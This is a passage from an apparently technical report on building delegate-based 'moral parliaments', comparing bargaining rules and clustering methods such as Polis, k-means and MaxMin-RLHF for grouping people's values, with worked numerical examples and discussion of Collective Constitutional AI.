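Rescaling can also discard information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) discusses two people who bargain over an indivisible item, with utilities that represent what each would pay. A solution that ignores units has to treat any such pair as though both valued the item at $50. *Rational Bargaining* argues that when the scales are meaningful, its conditions for rational bargaining lead to the utilitarian solution, which adds up utilities without rescaling them. Willingness to pay is a doubtful measure for a moral parliament, since richer people can pay more for the same satisfaction. Years of life or days spent waiting for treatment would be better candidates, at least among people who want the same kind of benefit.

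### Blocs and uncertain outcomes

If a delegate uses a geometric mean to evaluate lotteries, it also needs to know whether to calculate expected utilities before or after taking the mean. Suppose a bloc has two members with different causes, and a coin toss will send all its money to one cause or the other. Each member has an expected utility of 0.5, and the geometric mean of these expectations is 0.5. But if the delegate first takes the geometric mean for each result of the toss, it gets 0 for both heads and tails, and so values the lottery at 0. Only calculating the expected utilities first preserves the regrouping result. With an arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference.

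A delegate that follows the first order is indifferent between giving everything to one cause and giving everything to the other, yet it strictly prefers a coin toss between them, which a person who maximises expected utility would not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution has this feature in general. They don't consider it an objection by itself, since any rule that really differs from adding up must break some axiom of expected utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* likewise finds that neither the Nash solution nor a prominent rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is consistent with its standard of rational group choice. A designer who uses the Nash solution between blocs has already accepted this departure from expected utility, and using it inside them adds no new one.

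Economists have met the same difficulty with firms. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, study two cable television operators who merge and then negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets. Earlier models gave a coalition the preferences of an agent or of one typical member. Chae and Heidhues instead derive its preferences from those of all its members. They note that a single utility function cannot in general describe such a coalition's behavior, just as one may not describe the total demand of many consumers. Two members who share the risk of a breakdown in negotiations can both bargain more boldly, an effect that a model based on one typical member would leave out.

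### A function learned from everyone's answers

Instead of choosing one of these rules, a designer might train one model on the choices of everyone in the bloc. Developers of language models often do this with people's judgements about pairs of answers. The usual method gives each option a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one option to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, this method settles the disagreement as well as measuring what they want. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks options by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an option to a randomly chosen alternative.

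The Borda score can differ from all three of the earlier rules. Suppose the six members of the welfare bloc compare three ways of spending its 0.6: everything on poverty relief, everything on disease research, or a split of 0.4 and 0.2. At first the all-poverty option scores 67 percent, the split 50 percent and the all-disease option 33 percent, so the result agrees with the mean. The designer then adds two wasteful plans that nobody would choose. One gives each cause only 0.1, the other gives each only 0.05, and both leave the rest unspent. All six members prefer the split to both of these plans, so its score rises to 75 percent and it wins. The all-poverty option stays at 67 percent, because the supporters of disease research prefer even a wasteful plan to one that gives their cause nothing.

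Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace each set of answers with the majority's choice. The model then ranks options by how many of these pairwise comparisons they win, and the all-poverty option ranks first again. So a designer who trains one model for a bloc, in deciding which options to list and how to treat minority answers, also chooses a rule for combining the members' values, perhaps without noticing.

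### Choosing a rule

For a parliament that is meant to treat people equally, the geometric mean with weights by size is the safest choice, because the way people are grouped into blocs can't help or harm anyone. But it loses much of the advantage of using blocs. The designer still has to know every member's utilities, and the calculation still has a separate term for each distinct set of values, as it would with one delegate per person. The geometric mean is also sensitive to errors. If six members each gain 0.3 from a proposal but a survey records one gain as 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls by 16 percent and the geometric mean by 43 percent.

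The mean is a better choice when the members want the same thing and their answers differ only because of measurement error, since averaging then overrides nobody. When members do disagree, the mean is still defensible if their utilities are comparable and they could accept a utilitarian settlement. For example, patients who all want shorter waits could reasonably agree that the clinic with the most patients should come first, particularly if other decisions will favour other clinics. Some members may also have joined a bloc voluntarily, knowing that it would follow the sum of its members' utilities.

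The choice between the sum and the product matters less when there are only a few fixed options. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules led to different choices in 89 of 12,600 cases from a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. When the delegates can divide a budget freely, the rules will give different results much more often, and a minority's entire share can depend on which one the designer picks.

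None of these defences of the mean applies to the welfare bloc as first described. Its members' utilities are comparable only by assumption, and neither side values the other's cause at all. A designer who grouped them because both causes help people in need would be relying on a similarity that the six people don't care about. The two supporters of disease research should either keep their own delegates or have a bloc delegate that uses the geometric mean.

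## Drawing the groups from data

The welfare bloc exists only because somebody judged poverty relief and disease research to be alike. A designer can make that judgement by eye for ten people and four causes, but with thousands of people, the designer would collect data on what each person wants and use a statistical method to cluster those with similar values. Each cluster would get a delegate.

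This procedure is harder to rig, because nobody chooses the members of a bloc by name. But the designer still decides what to record, how to measure similarity, which clustering method to use and how many clusters to allow. Any of these decisions can add or remove a delegate.

### What the designer records

On Polis, an open-source web platform, participants submit short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software turns the votes into opinion groups. The software codes agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and enters the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.

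The table doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Someone who would give up everything else to protect a sacred site and someone who mildly likes the idea both enter a 1. A delegate needs to know the difference to bargain, so these votes can help sort people into blocs but can't supply the blocs' utility functions. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them.

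Most of the table is usually empty. In an experiment by Anthropic, discussed below, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. A full table would have 275,550 entries, so at most 14 percent were real votes. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, which makes people who voted on few statements look average. To limit this, it drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and multiplies everyone else's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far out. Small and colleagues call this correction somewhat ad hoc. Without it, people who voted little would cluster near the centre, and a designer might give them a delegate for moderate views that none of them had expressed.

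Developers of language models instead record which of two replies a person prefers. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey use only the share of people who prefer each reply. Those shares aren't enough to form groups. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply A to B, and 60 percent prefer C to D. Anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could hold both preferences. A designer who wants to draw groups later has to record who made each choice.

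### Measuring similarity

The simplest measure treats each person's votes as coordinates and takes the straight-line distance between two people. The result therefore depends on how many statements cover each topic. Suppose Ann agrees with Ben about taxes but not wildlife, and with Cai about wildlife but not taxes. With one statement on each topic, Ann is 2 units from both of them. If the list contains four versions of the tax statement, Ann is still 2 units from Ben but 4 from Cai, so a clustering method would put her with Ben. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness in models trained on choices between replies, where adding near-copies of one reply can change the scores of the others.

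Polis groups people by their positions on a two-dimensional map of their votes. It makes the map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes vary most, and uses two of these directions as the axes. Small and colleagues describe a 2015 consultation on whether Uber should operate in Taiwan, which had 1,238 participants and 98 statements after moderation. The first axis, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22 percent of the variation in the votes, and the second captured 6.2 percent. The other 72 percent had no effect on the grouping. A few people who disagree with everyone else about one matter would add little to the total variation, so the map would probably not show their disagreement, and they would get no delegate of their own.

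*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis isn't designed for yes-or-no data. Other methods don't require placing everyone on a two-dimensional map. For example, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, link people who give similar answers, then look for densely linked communities in the resulting network.

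The most suitable measure for a parliament may be one that compares people's decisions and ignores their stated values. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a set of guidelines from City St George's, University of London, proposes a principle of minimal decision divergence, under which decisions based on a shared value system should differ as little as possible from those that each member's own values would lead to. One way to apply it is to measure the distance between two people by how much their values lead them to different decisions. If one person supports poverty relief out of compassion and another out of justice, but both would choose the same budget, the distance between them is zero and one delegate can serve them both. The drawback is that the designer has to work out what each person would choose on the questions the parliament will face, and may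 not know those questions yet.

### Choosing the method and the number of clusters

Polis groups people with k-means, a method that divides them into a chosen number of clusters, k. It assigns each person to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and their centres. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, describes the method as very limited in the patterns it can find, but relatively predictable and easy to interpret.

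K-means can group a small minority with much of the majority. Suppose 96 people are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, and four people hold a distinct view at 16. If k is 2, giving the four their own cluster leaves a sum of squared distances of about 820. Splitting the 96 near the middle and putting the four with the nearer half leaves about 460, so k-means favours this division because it minimises that sum. The majority then gets two delegates, and the four share one of them with more than ten times as many people. If k is 3, the best division splits the 96 in half and gives the four their own cluster. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* warns that some people may end up in a cluster whose centre is far from them, and recommends "fair clustering" methods designed to represent everyone's attitudes.

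The choice of k, the number of groups, therefore matters a lot. Polis tries values from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient. For each person, this compares a, their average distance from members of their own cluster, with b, their average distance from members of the nearest other cluster. The score is the difference b − a, divided by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated cluster and close to 0 for someone on a boundary. According to Small and colleagues, a new number of groups has to score best four times in a row before the display changes. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), which analyses 119 Polis conversations, the upper limit is lower when there are few points to cluster. It is two, plus one for every twelve points, up to five.

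Polis therefore never reports a single group. The silhouette also doesn't show whether the groups are real. If opinion is spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, while cutting it into three, four or five equal pieces gives less than 0.6. Polis would report two groups, and two people standing side by side at the midpoint would have different delegates. To check whether there are separate groups, a designer can look for a gap between them or compare the silhouette with that of an evenly spread population.

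Polis's upper limit of five groups can also constrain the result. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) mentions a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation in lawmaking, in which Polis found five opinion groups. Because of the limit, Polis would not have shown a sixth group even if there was one.

Researchers don't always choose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. *Multiple Partitioning of Multiplex Signed Networks* (2018) groups votes in the European Parliament by how members divided on them. For Italian members, it uses four clusters, although another number scored higher, because the fourth isolates the unanimous votes. That is a sensible reason in research, but the same discretion over a parliament of delegates would let a designer create a delegate. New clusters there mostly came from splitting an existing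 one. If clusters of people behaved the same way, adding a cluster would usually give one bloc two delegates instead of one and leave the other blocs unchanged.

A different method can sort the same people into quite different groups. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) groups 434 members of the 1984 US House of Representatives by how they voted on 16 key questions. Sorting them by party gives 267 Democrats and 167 Republicans, but the statistical model finds five clusters, the largest with 145, 125 and 83 members. If each group had one delegate who cast one vote per member, and a majority could decide, the Democrats' delegate would win every time in the party grouping. With the five clusters, no delegate would have the 218 votes needed to win alone, so they would have to negotiate.

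### Whether the same groups come back

Many clustering methods begin from random starting positions, so a designer should check that different starts give the same groups. For Polis, *It Takes Three to Converse* reports that six random starts produced identical groupings in 97.8 percent of cases. But the live software also carries its axes, centres and number of groups over from one update to the next, so the result can depend on earlier updates as well as the final votes. A designer should therefore also recompute the groups from scratch after voting closes and check whether the number of delegates changes.

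Resampling tests whether the groups depend on which people took part. The designer draws a new sample of the same size from the participants, allowing repeats, and runs the clustering again. After many rounds, the designer scores each pair of people by how often they ended up in the same cluster. A pair that shares a cluster in 95 percent of rounds can reasonably share a delegate, but at 55 percent the choice to group them is close to arbitrary. The study of the 1984 House gets similar scores from its statistical model, which estimates the probability that each pair of members belongs to the same cluster.

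However, a group can fail this test only because it is small. In the example of 96 people and four others, k-means with k set to 3 gives the four their own cluster if they fill at least three places in the new sample. In roughly a quarter of samples they fill two or fewer, and the method then tends to use all three clusters to divide the majority, even though the gap between the four and everyone else is as wide as before. A designer who deleted every unstable cluster would therefore remove small minorities even when their views were distinct.

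Some views may not appear in the sample at all. If one adult in a thousand holds a view, a random sample of 1,002 adults has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. In the United States, over 200,000 adults would hold that view.

### Opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic used these groups in an experiment to help choose principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the American public proposed principles and voted on them. The 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that the training method couldn't meet, such as that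 the AI should report illegal activity.

Polis's standard method produced two groups. The published chart gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to 92 more than the number of participants, so it is safest to treat the split as roughly two to one. The groups had no delegates and did no bargaining. Huang and colleagues used them to score the statements by what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus:

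score of a statement = the product, over all groups, of the share of the group that agrees with it

The score is high only if every group tends to agree, which Small and colleagues say helps to protect against the tyranny of the majority. Suppose one group contains 90 percent of the population and another the remaining 10 percent, and compare two statements:

| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Support overall | Consensus score | Score if group size is the exponent |
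|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The second statement wins under the consensus score, though far fewer people support it. The formula has the same structure as a Nash product that weights every group equally, whatever its size. In a population of 100, one more supporter in the small group would raise the first statement's score from 0.18 to 0.27, while one more in the large group would raise it only to 0.182. If the groups were weighted by size, with each group's share of the population as its exponent, the first statement would win.

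The small group has this influence only if the clustering separates it from everyone else. Suppose the main axis of the map instead reflects some other issue and splits the population in half, with five members of the small group on each side. Support for the first statement is then 83 percent in both halves, so it scores 0.69. The second statement still scores 0.36, so the first now ranks higher.

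The number of groups also changes how strict the score is. Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement passes if about 85 percent of each group agrees with it. If Polis had found five groups, the same cut-off would have required about 94 percent in each, because the score would be the product of five numbers below 1 instead of two. To compare scores from different conversations, a designer could take the square root for two groups, the fifth root for five, and so on.

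*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants choose end up governing the model. But the formula requires more than an overall majority. A statement can't reach 0.723 unless at least 72 percent of each group agrees with it, so neither group could impose a principle that the other mostly rejected. The objection does apply to anyone who disagrees with most of their own group, since a principle could pass with over a quarter of either group withholding agreement.

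The participants had little conflict to resolve. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of votes that agree and disagree, and the median was 0.25. If nobody passed, this means a split of about 88 to 12, so the two groups were not camps with opposing ideas about chatbots. The experiment also can't show how much the grouping mattered. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and the first showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested. To isolate the effect of the consensus score, they would have needed to train a third model on principles chosen by overall support. Those principles would probably have been similar to the ones chosen by consensus score, because most statements had broad support.

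### Hidden groups among people who rate AI replies

Polis displays its groups, but the groups in the data that developers use to train language models are usually invisible, because the developers fit a single reward model, a function that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the people who supply the choices belong to different groups, the fitted preferences are an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

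Suppose 80 percent of the people prefer a long reply nine times out of ten, and the other 20 percent prefer it one time in ten. Together they choose the long reply 74 percent of the time, so a single reward model scores it higher and the minority gets the opposite of what it wants. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a single reward model is used. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

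One proposal is to learn several reward models at once through expectation-maximisation. This starts with rough versions of the models and estimates which one best explains each person's choices. It then refits each model to the people whose choices it explains best, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. The language model is then trained to maximise the reward of whichever group it serves worst, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In this report's terms, each reward model is a delegate, and the parliament follows the maximin rule.

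Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. In one test, based on film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Using a single reward model led to text that was very positive but not short. They report that their method served both groups and improved significantly on earlier methods. But the test was easy because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so short, positive text could satisfy everyone. It doesn't show how well the method works for groups that want opposite things.

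An advantage of the maximin rule when the groups come from data is that its result doesn't change if the clustering splits a uniform group in two, because the worst-served group is as badly off as before. The rule is much more vulnerable to clusters that shouldn't be there. Suppose style B gives the majority and the minority a reward of 0.6 each, and style C gives them 0.5 each. The rule picks B. Then the method forms a third cluster from a few careless participants whose random answers happen to favour C, with a reward of 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The lowest reward is now 0.3 under B and 0.5 under C, so the rule switches to C, and everyone who answered carefully gets 0.5 instead of 0.6.

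Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because a reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged but makes that group look better served than the others. The designer therefore has to fix a common zero point before asking who is worst off, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original model. Even then, the groups' units may not match. The Nash solution avoids both problems because it subtracts a disagreement point and doesn't depend on units.

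Later work has changed the approach more than it has solved these problems. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations and replaces it with a way of mixing different preferences after training. It also discusses a method in which the designer chooses a weight for each reward, with weights that sum to 1, so the worst-served group need not decide the outcome. But *MPO* describes the rewards as dimensions, which can be qualities of a reply rather than groups of people. If the rewards stand for brevity and positive tone, no group's share of the population determines the weights.

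Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey covers methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the shares of people who prefer each reply. One of these, Nash learning from human feedback, is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. It avoids forcing conflicting preferences onto one scale of scores, but it doesn't use groups, so a designer couldn't get a list of delegates from it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that developers have not yet applied methods for diverse preferences to widely available models.

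### Agreements that form their own groups

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) draws the groups and combines the values inside each one at the same time, whereas in the methods described so far the designer draws the groups first. Each person has a table rating how well each option serves each value, and a list of weights for how much each value matters to them. Each person's confidence bounds limit how far an agreement may move from their own ratings and weights.

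A computer agent acts for each person and links to other agents whose positions lie within both sides' bounds. In every round, it moves a little towards the linked agents' positions and a little back towards the person's own. If two agents drift too far apart, they drop the link and may link to others that have come closer. Eventually every linked set of agents reaches a common position, which becomes that group's agreement. The number of groups depends on the bounds.

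The agreement inside each group maximises the sum of the members' utilities. A person's utility falls with the square of d/(1 − w), where d is the distance between the agreed rating and their own, and w is the weight they give the value. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give an example in which four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four had to agree, the best shared rating would be about 3.1, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The second friend's rating counts four times as much as the first's, because 1/(1 − 0.6)² is four times 1/(1 − 0.2)².

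This does more than let people concentrate their influence where they care most. It also gives a person with one overriding concern far more total influence inside a group than a person who spreads their weight across several values. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.9 has 64 times the pull on that value of someone who gives it 0.2. If the second person gives 0.2 to each of five values, their total pull is about 8, compared with 100 from the single weight of 0.9. A parliament is meant to prevent this by giving every delegate a fixed number of votes.

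Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. The first came from a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, where residents assessed six energy policies. The data covered 876 participants and five values, including cost-effectiveness, cooperation and self-determination. The second came from the 2017 European Values Study, with each of 36 countries treated as one agent. The researchers based the bounds on the distances between participants, starting with the distance within which a quarter of all pairs fall.

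| Bound | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not run, since one group had already formed |

The same Dutch residents could therefore have anywhere from one delegate to 45. The tightest bound produced one large group and many small ones, often of a single person. If all 45 delegates had equal weight, the large group would have only a forty-fifth of the total. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues favoured the eight groups as the best balance between people's utilities and an interpretable result. One of the eight ranked the policy of becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among the six, and another ranked it last.

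People's utilities improved substantially compared with an earlier method that produces one agreement for everyone. This is expected because the utility measures how close people are to their own group's agreement. It would reach its maximum if everybody formed a group alone, so a designer can't use it to choose the number of groups. It also measures closeness to an agreement on values, while the municipality still has to adopt one energy policy for all eight groups. Somebody has to bargain over that policy, and the eight agreements could serve as the delegates' instructions.

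In principle, people could choose their own bounds and so decide how much to concede before they want a separate delegate. That would answer the complaint that a designer puts people into blocs without their consent, but in both tests the researchers chose the bounds. If people chose, those who refused to compromise would keep a delegate that pursued exactly what they wanted, so the weights would have to prevent them from also gaining influence.

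In their guidelines, Abia Alonso and colleagues explain when several agreements are better than one. Some people associate the value of security with gun control, and others with being able to defend themselves with guns, so an average of their ratings might represent nobody. The researchers suggest either clustering people by how they interpret the value and producing an agreement for each cluster, or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that people disagree about priorities instead of meanings. The second option keeps everyone in one framework, but it works only if the designer has noticed the ambiguity.

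When a group does need a single position, the guidelines offer a family of rules that raise each person's distance from a possible position to a power p, then choose the position with the smallest total. Suppose nine people stand at 0 on a scale and one stands at 1. With p at 1, the result is 0, and the one person has no effect. With p at 2, it is 0.1, the average. As p rises without limit, the result approaches 0.5, halfway between the two views. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend a p of 1 when people's values are similar and a higher p when they differ widely. The choice of p therefore matters less if the clustering has grouped people with similar values.

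### Do people's values come in types?

A list of value groups makes most sense if people's values form distinct types, with many people near each type and few in between. Researchers can test this by fitting a statistical model in which each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical survey answers, and checking whether adding classes explains the answers better. But a model with five classes can fit well even if there aren't five kinds of people. When opinion varies smoothly, several classes can still describe it better than one, just as a staircase with more steps follows a slope more closely.

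The types found can easily depend on the questions asked, as the European data show. At the median bound, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found a more religious group, mostly Eastern European countries along with Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive group of mostly Western European countries. The division rests on three survey questions, about divorce, homosexual couples as parents and the importance of religion. Questions about taxes or the environment might divide the countries differently. They also report that the more religious group viewed both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably, which is surprising enough that a designer should check the coding before writing any delegate's instructions. And because each country counts as one agent, the result doesn't show whether individual Europeans fall into two types. A country where half the people are devout and half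 are not would look the same as one where everybody is moderately religious.

The evidence for groups is better when the issue has two sides. In the Uber consultation, the main axis separated people who supported the company from those who didn't, and the groups had recognisable concerns, such as unfair competition on one side and better service on the other. Yet nearly everyone supported liability insurance and fair regulation. Dinkelberg and colleagues claim that their network method can find separate opinion groups even when nobody holds extreme opinions, so polarisation is not essential. Their groups don't overlap, however, because the method puts each person in exactly one.

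People's preferences about AI seem to fall less neatly into types. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written descriptions of how an AI model should behave, from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other value, including friendliness and help (23 percent), usefulness (22 percent) and politeness (22 percent). Some requests conflicted directly. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. Of the 11 percent who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will say or do, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected.

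These totals don't show whether people who make one request also tend to make another. If the people who want a human-like AI also tend to reject guardrails, a designer could treat them as a group. If the two preferences are unrelated, there are at least four combinations to represent, and every further disputed question could double the number. The answers also averaged only about 40 words, so someone who didn't mention politeness may still care about it. The researchers who classified the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the apparent differences between people must come from how the researchers read their answers.

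A deeper problem was that people used the same word to mean different things. Among those who explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted it to rely on experts or reputable sources, and others wanted it to give unpopular views that they thought institutions suppressed. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes the same difficulty with the good of the community. One person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs while another opposes it because it damages the environment, and both appeal to that value.

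Clustering people by the values they name would put half of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents in a single group that values truthfulness. The group's delegate would have to decide whether an AI should defer to scientific consensus, which some members want and others regard as censorship. A designer could discover this conflict beforehand by showing people several replies to the same disputed question and grouping them by the replies they chose.

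## Placing people with mixed or overlapping values

Most clustering methods put each person in exactly one cluster. But a person may share some values with people in one cluster and other values with people in another, so a designer has to decide how the parliament should represent that person.

Suppose three people share a budget of 1. Two of them care only about poverty relief. The third, Rosa, values a unit of money at 0.3 if it goes to poverty relief and at 0.7 if it goes to wilderness. Utilities are linear, the disagreement point is zero, and the delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution.

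### Rosa's delegate

The simplest option is to put Rosa in the group whose values are closest to hers. She prefers wilderness, so she becomes the only member of the wilderness group, which has a weight of 1 against 2 for poverty relief. The designer could instead split her weight, giving 0.7 to the wilderness delegate and 0.3 to the poverty delegate, for totals of 0.7 and 2.3. Or Rosa could have her own delegate, who trades the two causes off as she would.

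| Treatment of Rosa | Wilderness | Poverty relief | Rosa's utility | Utility of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the nearer cluster | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Weight split between two delegates | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| A delegate of her own | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

The last row needs a derivation. Let x be the value Rosa puts on wilderness, 1 − x the value she puts on poverty relief, and w the share of the budget that goes to wilderness. Her utility is (1 − x)(1 − w) + xw, which simplifies to (1 − x) + (2x − 1)w. The delegates therefore

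maximise 2 ln(1 − w) + ln((1 − x) + (2x − 1)w).

At a maximum with some money for both causes, the slopes of the two terms balance:

(2x − 1) / ((1 − x) + (2x − 1)w) = 2 / (1 − w).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in w gives 4x − 3 = 3(2x − 1)w, so

w = (4x − 3) / (3(2x − 1)).

This applies when x is above 0.75. Below that, moving any money out of poverty relief lowers the sum, so wilderness gets nothing. Its share rises to 0.11 when x is 0.8, 0.25 when x is 0.9, and 1/3 when Rosa cares only about wilderness.

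With x at 0.7, Rosa already has a utility of 0.3 when poverty relief gets the whole budget. Moving the first hundredth of the budget to wilderness raises her utility by 0.004, or 1.3 percent, but lowers the other two people's utilities by about 1 percent each, so the Nash product falls. If a delegate who pursued only wilderness replaced Rosa's own, that delegate would get no utility from poverty relief, and the Nash product would be zero until wilderness got some money.

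Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) prove in *Funding Public Projects* that, under the Nash solution, each person's part of the budget can be attributed to causes in proportion to the utility she gets from each. They also describe how to approximate the solution in rounds. In Rosa's case, each cause starts with half the budget. She gets a utility of 0.35 from wilderness and 0.15 from poverty relief, so she puts 70 percent of her third into wilderness, whose share of the budget becomes 0.23. The method of splitting her weight stops here, but the Nash approximation continues. In the next round, she gets 0.23 from poverty relief, which now has more money, and only 0.16 from wilderness, so she puts 42 percent of her third into wilderness, and its share drops to 0.14. Further rounds take it towards zero.

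The gap between the treatments is this large because nobody else supports wilderness. If a fourth person cared only about wilderness, wilderness would get 0.50 if Rosa were in the wilderness bloc, 0.43 if her weight were split, and 0.40 if she had her own delegate. The decision rule matters too. Under proportional chances voting, Rosa's own delegate would vote for wilderness and give it a one-third chance of the whole budget. The other two delegates couldn't offer her anything she would prefer to that lottery without making themselves worse off.

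In other cases, personal delegates leave everyone better off. Suppose Ivo values a park at 1 and a library at 0.9, while Lena values a museum at 1 and the library at 0.9. If the designer assigns each of them to their favourite cause, the park and the museum get half the budget each, and each person gets a utility of 0.5. If the designer instead splits each person's weight between causes in proportion to their values, the library gets 47 percent of the money and both utilities rise to 0.69. If Ivo and Lena have their own delegates, the delegates agree to put everything into the library, and each person gets 0.9. Delegates for single causes miss this deal because none of them represents a person who likes two of the options. Brandl and colleagues prove more generally that a rule can't always be efficient if it spends each person's money only on her favourite projects.

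A personal delegate gives people a reason to misreport their values. If Rosa claimed to care only about wilderness, wilderness would get a third of the budget, and her true utility would rise from 0.30 to 0.43. She would gain less by lying if her weight were split, because she would start from 0.39. Brandl and colleagues note that people can benefit under the Nash rule by pretending to like popular projects less, and they cite a theorem by Hylland that every efficient rule except dictatorship is open to misrepresentation. The designer therefore has a reason to infer people's values from many choices, where exaggeration is harder to keep up, instead of asking them for two numbers.

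### Several values or one uncertain view

By Rosa's own measure, her personal delegate gets her the worst of the three results, but that doesn't make the delegate unfaithful. Assigning her to the wilderness bloc gets her more because it overstates her case, which leaves the other two people worse off. Whether her personal delegate represents her correctly depends on what 0.7 and 0.3 mean.

The proportions may describe two things that Rosa values at once. If so, she would give up one unit of spending on wilderness for anything over 2.33 units on poverty relief. Her own delegate would apply this exchange rate exactly. A wilderness delegate would refuse the exchange however much poverty relief was offered, so splitting her weight between delegates misrepresents her even if the split matches her proportions.

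The numbers may instead describe Rosa's uncertainty. She might be 70 percent confident that only wilderness matters and 30 percent confident that only poverty relief does. If the whole budget goes to poverty relief, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the parliament has achieved nothing of value. She may want to hedge against that by splitting her weight.

The two cases are easiest to tell apart when the numbers are equal. Someone who values both causes at 0.5 doesn't mind how the parliament divides the money, so her delegate would leave the matter to the other two, even if poverty relief got everything. Someone who is evenly torn between two views might object strongly to that result. Splitting her weight between the two views would give wilderness a sixth of the budget. A designer could therefore ask people with mixed profiles whether they would mind if all the money went to one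 of their causes.

Doubt doesn't always call for a split, however. If Rosa handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected value across theories, and the two theories measure value in comparable units, her utility is again 0.3 times the money for poverty relief plus 0.7 times the money for wilderness. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) propose merging all theories with comparable units into one "virtual" theory, by adding up their values weighted by credence. They then hold a vote among the theories that nobody knows how to compare, with influence in proportion to credence. Under this procedure, Rosa would get a single delegate if she can say how bad a mistake about wilderness would be compared with a mistake about poverty, and separate delegates if she can't.

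### A parliament inside each person

A designer who doesn't want to choose one treatment for everybody could use two levels of parliament. Each person has an inner parliament that represents their own values or theories, and its decisions become the instructions for that person's delegate in an outer parliament. Every person has the same weight in the outer parliament, however many views they hold.

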